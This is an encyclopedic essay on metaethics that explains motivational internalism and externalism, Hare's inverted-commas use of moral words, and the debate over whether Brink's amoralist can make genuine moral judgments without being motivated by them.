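# Inverted-commas moral judgment and the amoralist

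## Moral judgment and motivation: the terms of the dispute

A moral judgment is a person's own verdict, spoken or only thought, that something is right, wrong, good or bad. An amoralist is someone who appears to make sincere moral judgments but has no motivation at all to act on them. Whether an amoralist could exist is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. The answer depends on how judging an act wrong is related to wanting to avoid it. In the inverted-commas use of a moral word, which the British philosopher R. M. Hare described in 1952, a speaker calls an act "wrong" to report that other people count it as wrong, without judging it wrong herself. Appealing to this use later became the main reply to the puzzle about the amoralist.

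Suppose Marta and Owen attend the same lecture on factory farming, and afterwards both say that eating meat is wrong. Marta likes steak, and giving it up takes her months of effort. Owen shrugs and keeps eating meat. He can explain the argument as well as she can, and he isn't saying it to please anyone. Have both of them judged that eating meat is wrong?

Many people would hesitate to call Owen's moral judgment sincere. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, note that we expect someone who judges meat-eating wrong to avoid it, and that we are likely to doubt her sincerity if she shows no sign of wanting to. But a case like Owen's is plausible. A blog post, *the moral behavior of ethics professors* (2013), describes an ethicist who reads the arguments for vegetarianism, accepts them, teaches them with inward conviction, and does not change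 her diet.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, asked philosophers and other academics to rate regularly eating the meat of mammals on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, and then asked whether they had eaten any at their last evening meal. Of those who rated it bad, 27% said they had, compared with 47% of those who rated it neutral or good. None of the twelve who gave it the worst possible rating said they had. These are self-reports, and people who claimed to eat little meat seem to have under-reported it somewhat. Still, judgment and conduct are clearly, though loosely, correlated. The survey doesn't show how the 27% felt about eating it. Some may have felt guilty and others may have had no qualms, and the philosophical dispute is about the second group.

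Motivational internalism is the view that, necessarily, whoever makes a moral judgment is motivated to some degree to act on it. Motivational externalism is the view that the connection between moral judgment and motivation is contingent. It may be nearly universal, but it depends on what people happen to care about. An internalist will therefore say that if Owen really has no motivation to avoid meat, he hasn't judged that eating it is wrong, even if he sincerely says he has. An externalist will say that he may well have made that judgment and not care. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, 41% of 1,429 respondents accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39% towards externalism, with about 12% undecided.

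The main argument for internalism is that people's motivation reliably changes when their moral judgment does. Suppose a woman protests outside an abortion clinic because she thinks abortion is wrong, and a friend then convinces her that it isn't. We would expect her to stop going, unless she were, for example, depressed or weak-willed. The philosopher Michael Smith argued in 1994 that a necessary connection between judgment and motivation explains this best. Externalists explain it by saying that a good person wants to do what is right, so her motivation changes when her view of what is right changes. Smith objected that such a person would care only derivatively about justice or her friends' welfare, and would have made a fetish of doing right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) collects the externalist replies. David Copp pointed out that someone can want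 to do right and also care directly about other people, and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir added that a desire that first grows out of the wish to be moral can later operate without it. These replies seem adequate, and if they are, the protester example doesn't favor either side much.

### Weakness of will

Internalism comes in a strong and a weak form. On the strong form, a moral judgment suffices for action, so anyone who judges that she ought to do something does it if she can. On the weak form, the judgment brings some motivation, which other motives may outweigh. The definition given above is the weak form, and most internalists today hold that or something weaker.

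Hare held the strong form, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out his reasoning. A judgment such as "I ought to stop eating meat" has the function of guiding conduct. It can do that only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?", and Hare thought that only a command to oneself, "Let me stop", could answer it. So whoever sincerely accepts the judgment accepts the command, and sincerely accepting a command to oneself means carrying it out, if the moment has come and one is able. On his view, then, people always do what they think they ought to do, so far as they can.

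Hare held that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something will do it if she can. Common experience seems to refute this. Marta, three weeks into a new diet, orders a burger and thinks while eating it that she shouldn't. Hare could say either that the craving made her literally unable to refrain, or that she was using "ought" in inverted commas, to refer to other people's standards. Both things happen, but they don't cover every case. J. L. Austin imagined a college dinner where the ice cream is divided into one segment per person, and he calmly takes two, perhaps against his principles. Nothing compels him, and we need not suppose that the principles are other people's.

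Cases like these count against only the strong form. Marta's judgment gave her some motivation to avoid the burger, but other motivation outweighed it. The weak form requires only that she had some. Faraci and McPherson (2016), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, make the same point about Allan Gibbard's thesis that someone who genuinely judges that she ought to act, and is of one mind about it, will try to do so. They say the thesis seems implausible because it leaves no room for weakness of will, which the requirement of some motivation allows.

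Donald Davidson took a position between the two. He held that a person who judges one option better than another also wants it more, which he called a mild form of internalism. Combined with the principle that people who act intentionally do what they want more, this makes weakness of will seem impossible again. Davidson replied that the weak-willed person has reached only a judgment relative to her reasons (all things considered, it would be better to refrain) and not the unconditional judgment that refraining is better. Marta's thought over the burger may not have been qualified in this way. The weak form does not need the distinction, because it makes no claim about which motive is stronger.

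A harder objection to the weak form comes from people who seem to have lost moral motivation altogether. A deeply depressed man may still think that he ought to help his neighbour but feel no inclination to do so. Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, describes as a powerful counterargument the possibility that practical irrationality defeats moral motivation completely but leaves the judgment intact. One reply is that the man still has some motivation, too faint for him to notice. That may be true of some depressed people, but internalism becomes very hard to test if its defenders always appeal to unnoticeable motives. Many internalists instead limit the claim to people who are practically rational or psychologically normal, a restriction known as conditional internalism. The depressed man's case also differs from ordinary weakness of will, in which a person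 feels the moral motive but gives in to a competing one.

The labels "strong" and "weak" are used inconsistently in this literature. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation* calls "strong" the thesis that judgment necessarily brings some motivation, even if self-interest overrides it; this report calls that thesis weak. The Stanford entry on moral motivation uses the labels to distinguish judgments that motivate without the help of a desire from judgments that merely have a necessary connection to motivation.

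Discussions of weakness of will also tend to be about a different judgment, that something is the best thing to do overall. Owen judges that eating meat is morally wrong, but he might think that morality doesn't settle what he should do. For this reason, Faraci and McPherson separate the two judgments. It is fairly easy to imagine someone unmoved by moral demands, but much harder to imagine someone unmoved by her own conclusion about what she ought to do overall. They suggest that even this may be possible if her idea of what she ought to do disregards everything she cares about.

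### Judgments and moral facts

Another view, also called internalism, concerns moral facts and reasons, whereas motivational internalism concerns judgments. Stephen Darwall coined the terms "judgment internalism" and "existence internalism" for the two views in 1983, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Motivation*. Judgment internalism holds that a state of mind is a moral judgment only if it has the right connection to motivation. Existence internalism holds that something is good, right, or a reason for acting only if it could motivate someone who grasped it.

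J. L. Mackie found an extreme version of existence internalism in Plato, for whom knowledge of the Form of the Good is enough to make the philosopher-kings pursue it against any contrary inclination. Mackie thought that objective values would have to motivate people in this way, and concluded that there are none. Bernard Williams held a much more modest version, on which a person has a reason to do something only if he could come to be motivated to do it, given what he already cares about. On this view Owen might have no reason to give up meat, but it would not follow that he has failed to judge that eating meat is wrong.

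The two kinds of internalism differ most plainly when a judgment is false. If a man is convinced that dancing is wrong, and it isn't, judgment internalism implies that he has some motivation not to dance. Existence internalism implies nothing about his motives, because there is no wrongness for him to grasp. If a practice is wrong but nobody has ever thought so, there is no judgment for judgment internalism to apply to, but existence internalism still implies that the wrongness could move people if they noticed it. Somebody can therefore accept either view and reject the other. Moral rationalism, the thesis that a moral obligation always gives a reason to act, is distinct from both. From here on, "internalism" means motivational internalism about judgments.

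### Three claims that seem to conflict

Internalism matters beyond moral psychology because it bears on what moral judgments are. Cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. Expressivism, a form of non-cognitivism, is the view that they are, or express, attitudes such as disapproval or intention. For a cognitivist, Marta's verdict on meat is the same kind of state as her belief that the shop shuts at six. An expressivist would compare it to being against something.

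The other ingredient is the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, which holds that belief does not move anyone without desire. Faraci and McPherson retell an analogy of Elizabeth Anscombe's that illustrates the idea behind it. A detective follows a man round a grocery and writes down whatever he puts in his trolley. The shopper also has a list, and the two lists may match word for word. But the shopper uses his list to decide what goes into the trolley, while the detective changes hers to fit what is already there. Beliefs work like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's. If beliefs and desires are separate states with separate roles, a person could have any given belief and lack any given desire.

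Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates the conflict that he first set out in 1994. Slightly simplified, it holds between three claims:

1. Moral judgments are beliefs (cognitivism).
2. Necessarily, whoever makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it (internalism).
3. Motivation requires a desire, and no belief necessarily brings a desire with it (the Humean theory).

Suppose that all three are true and that Marta judges eating meat to be wrong. According to cognitivism, her judgment is a belief. According to the Humean theory, she could have that belief without any desire that would move her to avoid meat, and so without motivation. Internalism rules this out. The conflict remains even if people generally want to do what is right, because internalism requires that nobody could make a moral judgment without having that desire, and it is hard to see why the desire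 should be necessary.

Each of the traditional camps gives up one claim. Expressivists such as A. J. Ayer reject cognitivism: if judging an act wrong is already a motivating attitude, there is no gap left for a desire to fill. They then have to explain why moral judgments look so much like descriptions of how things are. Externalists such as Philippa Foot reject internalism, and owe an account of why motivation follows judgment as dependably as it does. John McDowell and other anti-Humeans reject the Humean theory. Some of them think that a moral belief moves a person directly, others that it produces the desire which does. Their difficulty is the one about the lists, since a single state would have to answer to the facts, as beliefs do, and also press for changing them. (Some give up more than one claim. Russ Shafer-Landau holds that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but don't always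 do so, and rejects both internalism and the Humean theory.)

Smith thinks the conflict is only apparent. He argues that a judgment that an act is right is a belief about what we would all want done if we were fully rational. Someone who has that belief but lacks the matching desire is irrational by her own standards. Judgment and motivation therefore go together in everyone who is rational, though the belief and the desire remain separate states. This proposal requires that fully rational people would converge in what they want. Star, in *Smith, Michael*, reports that Smith once considered this a fairly obvious conceptual truth but later came to treat it as closer to an open question. David Brink gave a simpler response to the puzzle, arguing that internalism no longer contradicts the other two claims once it allows exceptions for the irrational.

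Jon Tresan found another way to keep all three, which Björklund and colleagues explain with his comparison to planets. A planet necessarily orbits a star, but nothing in its make-up forces it to. The same lump of rock adrift in space would just not count as a planet. Perhaps, in the same way, a belief counts as a moral judgment only when motivation accompanies it. Marta's belief could then exist without the desire, as the Humean theory requires, but it would not count as a moral judgment. If Tresan is right, the step from internalism to expressivism fails even when internalism is true, because the necessity comes from how we classify beliefs and shows little about their nature.

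In the companion results, PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 69% of respondents accepted or leaned towards cognitivism and 21% towards non-cognitivism. The 69% for cognitivism and the 41% for internalism add up to more than 100%, so some philosophers hold both views, unless rather different people answered the two questions. Those who hold both must either reject the Humean theory or find a reconciliation like Smith's or Tresan's.

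Since internalism is a claim of necessity, no number of cases like Marta's could establish it, but a single possible case like Owen's would refute it, provided that he has really made a moral judgment and really feels no motivation. If Owen is possible, the best-known argument for expressivism loses its internalist premise, and cognitivists can keep the Humean theory. If he isn't, they have to answer that argument some other way. This is why so much of the debate has been about the amoralist. Brink made the amoralist a standard objection to internalism in the 1980s, and the internalist's most obvious answer was that such a person only says "wrong" in inverted commas. Hare had already applied the same idea to people who say that they ought to do something and then don't do it.

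## Hare's inverted-commas use of moral words

Hare introduced the inverted-commas use in *The Language of Morals* (1952) as an exception to prescriptivism, his general theory of moral words. Prescriptivism separates two components in the meaning of a word like "good". People may call a strawberry good because it is sweet, and a man good because he feeds his children and doesn't beat his wife. The characteristics differ, but in both cases the speaker is commending something. Hare called the commending component prescriptive meaning and the component that depends on the characteristics descriptive meaning.

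The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* defines prescriptive and descriptive meaning more exactly. A statement has prescriptive meaning if it entails at least one imperative, with the help of factual premises if necessary. It has descriptive meaning to the extent that factual conditions for its correct use define its meaning. "Lund is a university town" is purely descriptive. "You ought to visit your sick mother" is prescriptive, because on Hare's view it entails "Visit your sick mother". It may also be partly descriptive. If speaker and hearer agree about what makes such visits obligatory, the hearer learns a fact about the situation, perhaps that his mother is lonely.

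In the inverted-commas use, a speaker takes a word that normally commends or condemns and uses it only to describe. Hare thought that "good" and "ought" are mainly prescriptive, while "industrious" and "courageous" are primarily descriptive. The balance can also shift over time, as when a descriptive word acquires a commending force. A Gifford lecture, *The Theological Frontier of Ethics*, gives the example of "adult", which most people use for a stage of biological development but some use to praise a person for being independent-minded, politically progressive and liberal about sex.

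### The assent test

Hare's test for whether a speaker is using "ought" prescriptively relies on assent, as does his account of entailment. He said that one sentence entails another if assenting to the first and dissenting from the second is enough to show that a person has misunderstood one of them. So if "I ought to visit my mother" is prescriptive, someone who accepts it but rejects the command "Let me visit my mother" hasn't understood what she is saying. On Hare's test, a speaker who says "I ought to do X" makes what he called a value judgment if and only if she recognises that assenting to it requires her to assent to the command "Let me do X".

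In *The Language of Morals*, Hare distinguishes three readings of "I ought to do X", which Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) sets out in *Logic, Facts and Representation*. The speaker may mean that the standard people generally accept requires X, which is a fact about society. She may mean that she has a feeling that she ought to do X, which is a fact about her own mind. Or she may be making a value judgment, and her sentence entails "Let me do X" only in this third case. Hare added that one utterance could combine several of these. Rønnow-Rasmussen complains, with some justice, that Hare never explained how a person can state a sociological fact and prescribe in the same utterance.

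Hare illustrates the sociological reading with someone who says "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos" and means only that the accepted standard requires a visit. The hearer can agree entirely and stay at home without contradicting himself, because he has accepted a statement about etiquette, and no command follows from it.

### Four checks

The assent test identifies the inverted-commas use by what it lacks. A more positive account gives its truth conditions. In inverted commas, "X is wrong" is true if and only if some group G counts X as wrong. In the plain use, where a speaker makes her own moral judgment, the condition includes no group.

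Suppose Ines rents out holiday cottages in a village where most people keep the Sabbath strictly. She isn't religious, but she tells a guest, Tom, "Hanging out washing on a Sunday is wrong", to spare him an awkward morning. Later Agnes, a devout neighbour, says the same sentence to him and means it. Four checks show how much the two remarks differ.

Tom can find out whether Ines is right by asking around, or by hanging out a shirt and seeing whether people object. If hardly anyone in the village minds, she is mistaken. This evidence wouldn't settle whether Agnes is right. Tom might give the villagers' agreement some weight if he thought them wise about such things, but he would still have to ask whether the commandment to rest binds him, and whether hanging out a shirt is work.

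Suppose Tom thinks the rule is silly and says, "There's nothing wrong with it." He has contradicted Agnes but not Ines, who can answer that she agrees with him, though the village doesn't. To contradict her, he would have to say that the villagers no longer care. On Hare's theory, the clash between Tom and Agnes is largely practical. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command 4.3.2, “Moral Properties”*, a commentary on a book by Hare's son, Hare consistently held that the criteria a speaker has adopted give her moral statements their truth conditions. If Agnes goes by scripture and Tom by harm to other people, they could agree that the washing breaks a commandment and harms nobody. They would still disagree about whether to hang it out, a question on which Ines has taken no side.

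The third check is whether it makes sense to ask, "The villagers call it wrong, but is it?" Agnes would understand the question and say yes at once, but not because the villagers say so. If "wrong" keeps the meaning Ines gave it, the question becomes "The villagers count it as wrong, but do they count it as wrong?", which isn't worth asking. Tom can ask Ines a sensible question only by switching to the plain use, and then he is asking for a verdict she hasn't yet given.

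Finally, the village may change its mind, so that ten years later nobody there objects to Sunday washing. If Ines repeated her sentence then, it would be false, and she could drop it after changing her mind only about her neighbours. Agnes's sentence doesn't become false for that reason, and she may well say that the village has gone downhill. She may instead have given up the view along with everyone else, but then she has changed her mind about the washing.

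These checks can mislead when someone bases his own moral judgments on what other people think. Paul, another resident, has no religious objection to Sunday washing, but he thinks it wrong to upset one's neighbours over something so trivial. Like Ines, he will say that hanging it out is wrong, look to the villagers' attitudes for evidence, and withdraw the remark if they stop minding. But Paul is making his own judgment, and the villagers' opinion is his reason for it, whereas Ines's remark is about their opinion. If Tom objects that people have no claim to be spared the sight of a shirt, Paul has to defend his view and Ines doesn't. A survey of the village would settle the matter for Paul only because he already accepts a principle about neighbours, and no survey supports that principle.

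### Whose standards, and who notices

The truth condition depends on who G is. Hare allowed that G could be people in general, or a certain kind of people whom the speaker doesn't specify but the hearer can identify. Ines obviously means the villagers, but that could be all the residents, the churchgoers, or the few people who would complain. If the postman tells Tom that Sunday washing is fine, he and Ines may have different groups in mind and both be right. If the residents are evenly split, Ines's remark may be neither clearly true nor clearly false.

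Whether an inverted-commas judgment is true also depends on what it means for a group to count something as wrong. Suppose Tom brings a robot lawnmower to the village, where nobody has seen one before. No resident has condemned using one on a Sunday. If counting an act as wrong means having condemned it, then "Running a robot mower on a Sunday is wrong" is false in the inverted-commas sense. But Hare wrote of what an accepted standard requires, and a standard can cover cases that nobody has thought about. On that reading the sentence may be true, and Ines might work this out before any of the villagers do. Its truth could instead depend on what the villagers would say if asked, which can differ from what their standard implies because people misapply their own rules.

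A speaker may belong to the group whose opinion she reports. If someone asked Agnes about local customs, she could answer, "Round here that's wrong". She would then be doing much the same thing as Ines, though everyone knows that Agnes shares the opinion. Hare may have had cases like this in mind when he allowed combined readings. But the group needs some members who judge for themselves, or it would have no opinion to report, so it is hard to imagine a whole society that speaks only as Ines does.

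Ines knows that she is reporting, but Hare thought that a speaker might not know. He counted the sociological reading of "I ought" as a conscious inverted-commas use and the psychological reading as an unconscious one. A man who grew up in the village and left at eighteen might still feel uneasy when he sees sheets on a line on a Sunday. When he says "You shouldn't do that", he thinks he is giving a moral verdict, but on the psychological reading he is only stating that he has the feeling. The label "inverted commas" fits this case less well, because the statement is about him, and other people's standards are only the source of his feeling. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare later distinguished the judgment that one has a feeling from the judgment that expresses it. The man may be expressing his unease, in which case he isn't stating a fact about himself.

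If the quotation marks can be unconscious, we can't tell which use a speaker is making from her assurance that she means what she says. The check about change is more useful. We could ask the man what he would think if he learned that everyone in the village had abandoned the rule years ago. If he says "Oh, then it's fine", he was probably making a report without realising it, unless, like Paul, he thinks the villagers' feelings matter morally. If he says they should have kept the rule, his remark was more than a report. But he may not know what he would think, and there may be no fact about it until he has to decide.

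### What the inverted-commas use is not

The inverted-commas use is easy to confuse with direct quotation because of its name. When Tom tells his wife, "Agnes said, 'It's wrong'", his statement is true if Agnes spoke those words, even if she was joking. The truth of Ines's remark doesn't depend on anyone's words. It would be true in a village where nobody had ever said the sentence but everybody would be shocked to see the washing.

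Lying differs from inverted-commas use in what the speaker wants the hearer to believe. If Ines solemnly told Agnes that Sunday washing was wrong in order to impress her, she would be using the word in its ordinary sense, but insincerely. Agnes would understand her correctly but be deceived about her convictions. When Ines speaks in inverted commas she is sincere, and a hearer who thinks she has condemned the washing has misunderstood her. Hare's theory allows for insincere prescribing. Rønnow-Rasmussen cites Hare's example of a sadistic schoolmaster who orders his boys to be silent, hoping they will talk so that he can beat them. He has still given an order, even though he doesn't want them to obey it.

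Actors utter moral words without making moral judgments or reporting other people's. Hare described the proscenium arch as a device that cancels the speaker's commitment to what he says. He mentioned a rule that an actor who discovers a real fire backstage must shout an agreed expression other than "Fire!", since the audience might think "Fire!" was part of the play. An actor who says "That was wrong" on stage needn't think that anyone considers the act wrong, so asking people what they consider wrong could not show him to be mistaken.

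Hare listed two other uses that don't commit the speaker to a value judgment, the ironic and the conventional. If Ines rolls her eyes and calls the washing line "a scandal", she is mocking the villagers' standard, and her hearer has to know the standard to get the joke. In the conventional use, the speaker gives lip service, commending something just because everyone else does. A guest at an exhibition might call the paintings wonderful because that is the usual thing to say. Her remark doesn't mean that other people admire them, so she isn't mistaken if they don't.

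The use hardest to separate from the inverted-commas use is the habitual one, where a word has lost its commending force through long familiarity. Hare did not distinguish the two. In his account, people with very stable standards come to treat their value judgments as more and more purely descriptive, until the standard is "ossified" and the judgment gets into inverted commas. But a word used out of habit may simply stand for the characteristics it used to commend. A greengrocer who has sorted apples for forty years may say "good" of any apple over a certain size without bruises. Whether he is right depends on the apple, whereas whether someone who calls an apple good in inverted commas is right depends on what apple-buyers think. If buyers came to prefer small apples, the greengrocer could go on calling the same apples "good", but the inverted-commas judgment would have to change.

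Rønnow-Rasmussen also doubts the process Hare described, arguing that an utterance either prescribes or states a fact, and that it is hard to see how it could do more or less of either. Perhaps Hare meant that the speaker's desire gradually weakens and finally disappears, leaving only a belief. But having very settled standards doesn't seem to be a reason for losing the desire. Agnes, for example, has held the same views on the Sabbath for sixty years and cares about it as much as ever.

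Hare also denied that "ought" is ambiguous. He called moral words Janus-words, after the Roman god with two faces, because a speaker may emphasise one side of the meaning and neglect the other. Rønnow-Rasmussen is inclined to call a word ambiguous if it can signal either a command or a statement of fact. This disagreement makes little difference to telling the two uses apart. On either view, Ines has used the word in one of its accepted ways, though Hare held that the prescriptive use is primary and that the others derive from it.

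### Does Hare define moral judgment by decree?

Hare said he was making the assent test a matter of definition, proposing to count as a value judgment only what passes it. He didn't think anyone could prove, or even make plausible, that people always use "ought" in inverted commas when it doesn't entail a command, and he saw no other way around this difficulty. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) he wrote that making value judgments prescriptive by definition had turned out to be clearer.

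Hare can be accused of settling the argument through his choice of words. If a value judgment is by definition one that commits the speaker to a command, no case could count against the claim that value judgments do so. Owen, who says that eating meat is wrong and keeps eating it without a qualm, hasn't made a value judgment in Hare's sense, but he may still have made a moral judgment in the ordinary sense.

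Part of Hare's defence is that he had argued for a prescriptive use of moral words before he introduced the definition. Rønnow-Rasmussen points out that the definition appears late in *The Language of Morals* and is not a premise of that argument. The argument starts from the claim that a moral judgment can guide conduct only if it entails a command, which also underlies Hare's view of weakness of will. Hare added that an imperative can't follow from premises that contain none, so moral judgments, in their main use, can't be pure statements of fact.

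The weak premise is that only an imperative can guide conduct. Boatright asked why nothing else could be practical. Versenyi pointed out that "This is poison" guides action as well as any command, since someone who drinks the poison while insisting that he doesn't want to die either hasn't understood the warning or hasn't believed it. Hare had anticipated this kind of example, remarking years earlier that a man will take his trousers off faster if told that a scorpion has crawled up the leg than if ordered to. But such facts move only people with the relevant desires. Someone who dislikes looking at the sea can accept that a hotel faces the sea and book a room elsewhere. Hare wanted a tighter connection between accepting a moral judgment and acting on it.

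That reply depends on internalism. Boatright agreed that moral judgments guide action but saw no reason to think the connection must be logical, and the hotel example doesn't provide one. Rønnow-Rasmussen shares Hare's feeling that the connection is necessary but doubts that imperatives are needed to explain it. Suppose that "I ought to visit my mother" means "I have a stronger reason to visit her than not to". If having a reason for an action involves wanting to do it, and wanting is a disposition to act, then anyone who has the stronger reason will visit her, other things being equal. The sentence would then state a fact and still be logically tied to action. This is only a sketch, and it relies on a disputed claim about reasons, but it suggests that someone could accept internalism without Hare's imperatives.

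By 1987 Hare had stopped using the argument, because his opponents tended to deny that moral judgments entail imperatives. He still thought they do "if used prescriptively", which he called a tautology. The concession is fair, but it leaves open how many of what we ordinarily call moral judgments are prescriptive in his sense.

His better defence concerns moral change. If the criteria for "good" were part of its meaning, then anyone who questioned the accepted criteria, such as a defender of wife-beating, would be misusing the word. Hare thought this account would suit only a closed society where nobody could imagine standards changing. In a society like ours, people can use "good" to argue for new standards, which he explained by saying that the word's primary function is to commend.

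*The Theological Frontier of Ethics* accepts that the meaning of a word can't settle a moral dispute, but denies that commending something is enough to make a moral claim about it. Take a man who praises cowardice. Hare could say that this sounds like nonsense only because the word "cowardice" already contains society's condemnation, and that the man could instead list the neutral facts (running away in battle, telling lies to avoid discomfort) and commend those. Its reply to Hare is that if the man had nothing to say about the point of such behaviour, or whom it was supposed to benefit, we would think he had no moral sense rather than unusual moral standards. Standards are open to criticism because people can give reasons for and against them, and this could be true even if a speaker's words didn't commit him to act. The reply seems right. Hare's argument from change shows that people can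 revise their criteria, but not that everyone who makes a moral judgment must be motivated by it.

The assent test may also be unsuited to the word "ought". Price (2004), in *Richard Mervyn Hare*, notes that "He ought to have got home by now", unlike "He must have got home by now", doesn't entail that he has got home. By analogy, "I must go" may commit the speaker to going while "I ought to go" does not. Price wonders whether Hare's own conscientiousness led him to treat the two words as equivalent. If so, people can fail the test for a reason unrelated to inverted commas.

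Marta's burger is a case of this kind. She thinks she shouldn't eat it, but she does. By Hare's test she hasn't made a value judgment, unless the craving left her unable to stop. But if she learned that nobody else at the table sees anything wrong with eating meat, she would still think she shouldn't, so she wasn't reporting their opinion. Because the four checks don't involve motivation, they can give evidence about what a speaker means when her motivation is in dispute. Someone who is completely unmoved but would stand by his verdict after the group gave it up, and for reasons other than the group's opinion, is not using "wrong" in inverted commas. An internalist who claims the amoralist speaks in inverted commas needs evidence of this sort, because Hare's definition only gives a name to the judgments that pass his test.

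## Brink's amoralist and the inverted-commas reply

David Brink set out his argument from the amoralist in a 1986 paper, "Externalist Moral Realism", and again in his 1989 book *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*. Put into premises, it goes like this:

1. If internalism is true, nobody could make a genuine moral judgment and have no motivation at all to act on it.
2. We can conceive of an amoralist whose moral judgments are genuine.
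3. Whatever we can conceive of without contradiction is possible, so far as our concepts go.
4. So such an amoralist is possible, and internalism is false.

Most of the dispute is about what counts as a genuine moral judgment. Internalists can admit that some people talk about morality without caring about it, so Brink needs an amoralist who really makes the moral judgments she appears to make.

Whether conceiving of an amoralist shows that one is possible depends on what kind of claim internalism is. Bartkowiak, in *The Role of Internalism in Moral Theory*, quotes Brink's definition, on which it is part of the concept of a moral consideration that it motivates or gives a reason. Bartkowiak objects that a connection could be necessary without coming from the concept. Someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, though such water is impossible. Klassen, in *The Case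 for Externalism in Moral Theory*, finds a similar suggestion in Jeffrey Goldsworthy. The objection exposes a gap in Brink's argument, but an internalist who uses it has to say what investigation revealed the necessary connection. The usual evidence for internalism is our puzzlement at someone who says that an act is wrong and doesn't care, and that looks like evidence about concepts.

Brink's argument doesn't require amoralists to be common. *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005), a blog post defending him, quotes his explanation of why they aren't. If sympathy is a deep and widely shared human trait, most people will want, to some degree, to do what they think they owe others. Moral motivation would then be widespread and predictable without being necessary.

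### Who the amoralist is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the amoralist as apparently rational and strong-willed, and utterly indifferent. This excludes more familiar characters, such as Marta with her burger. A hypocrite who condemns lying so that people will trust him may not believe what he says, in which case he has not judged lying to be wrong. Or he may believe it and lie anyway, despite some inner resistance.

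People who are only partly indifferent are easier to mistake for amoralists. Lenman (1999), in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, points out that a moral judgment can move someone in many ways. Someone who thinks swearing is wrong might swear all day and still try to break the habit, urge others not to swear, bring up his children not to, or vote for a party that opposed it. Owen, who thinks eating meat is wrong and eats it without a qualm, would not be an amoralist about meat if he signed petitions against factory farms. On Lenman's generous definition of desire, he wouldn't be one even if he merely wished that he cared.

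Many everyday examples probably fail this test. Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* mentions a bully who accepts that he shouldn't taunt an overweight classmate, and two colleagues who start an affair although both believe cheating on their partners is wrong. Such people are common, but the bully may feel some reluctance that his enjoyment outweighs, and the colleagues may feel guilty.

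An internalist could say, as Bartkowiak suggests, that every apparent amoralist is like the bully, with moral motives that are always outweighed. Bartkowiak adds that a person may have a moral motive without being aware of it. Brink answered that an amoralist could still be completely indifferent to what she recognises as morally required. He can fairly say this because his argument needs only one possible case, however many actual people have faint moral motives.

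The amoralist also need not be indifferent to everything he judges wrong. Internalism is a claim about all moral judgments, so a single one that didn't motivate Owen at all would refute it, even if he kept his promises on principle. But if Owen's other moral judgments motivate him, the one that doesn't looks like a judgment he hasn't really made. That may be why the amoralists in this literature tend to be indifferent to morality as a whole.

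Some writers use "amoralist" for people who pose no difficulty for internalists. According to Klassen, David McNaughton's amoralist rejects morality altogether, and Jonathan Dancy's looks at it from outside and doesn't accept that it applies to her. If these people make no moral judgments about their own conduct, they can't be examples of someone who makes such a judgment and isn't moved by it.

Other examples go beyond indifference. Richard Joyce uses Eugenie, a Marquis de Sade character who is well brought up and has a particularly sensitive moral sense. After some libertines corrupt her, she still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but she is now repelled by what is good and attracted to what is wicked. Bromwich doubts that we can easily believe in someone who wants to do evil for its own sake. The example also requires more than a lack of motivation, so it is simpler to argue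 about someone who just doesn't care.

The most carefully described example is Patrick, whom Sigrún Svavarsdóttir invented in 1999. Virginia has risked her social position to help a victim of political persecution. She asks Patrick to help another victim, which he could do without apparent risk. Patrick agrees that he is morally obliged to help, but says he can't be bothered. Svavarsdóttir adds that he is honest to the point of cruelty and has nothing to gain by misleading Virginia. When his misdeeds go badly, he shows no regret or shame. But he will discuss moral questions intelligently and at length, and he usually ends by saying that he gave up trying to live by moral standards long ago.

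### The reply and Brink's objection

Internalists who give the inverted-commas reply say that Patrick has made no moral judgment. When he agrees that he is obliged to help, he means that people count helping as obligatory, much as Ines meant that the villagers count Sunday washing as wrong. This reading accounts for everything in the description. Patrick is sincere because the report is true and he believes it. He can discuss obligations intelligently because he knows what people think about them. He is unmoved because a fact about other people's standards need not interest him.

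The strength of the inverted-commas reply depends on which of Brink's claims it targets. Brink thought that some real people, such as certain sociopaths, don't care about moral considerations. Lenman argues that an inference to the best explanation loses its force once there is another suitable explanation, and the inverted-commas reply supplies one. He doesn't have to prove that it is correct for any particular person. But Brink also claimed that an amoralist who makes genuine moral judgments is conceivable. Showing that many apparent amoralists, or even all the actual ones, speak in inverted commas doesn't answer this claim. The internalist has to hold that anyone who fits Brink's description must be speaking in inverted commas, or must fail for some other reason to make a genuine moral judgment.

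Brink complained that the reply doesn't take the amoralist seriously enough, partly because it dismisses a traditional problem, "Why should I be moral?", as a confusion about words. He cited Thrasymachus, who defends injustice in Plato's *Republic*, and the Fool in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who asks whether breaking an agreement might sometimes be reasonable. Klassen doubts that either is the kind of amoralist Brink needs. Thrasymachus argues that injustice is a virtue because it pays, so he is proposing to revise accepted views about virtue. The Fool seems to wonder whether he has sufficient reason to keep an agreement, not whether he has any reason at all. A person can ask either question while still being motivated to be just. Klassen suspects that Brink's argument gets its appeal from the older and more familiar question of whether morality should win when it conflicts with self-interest.

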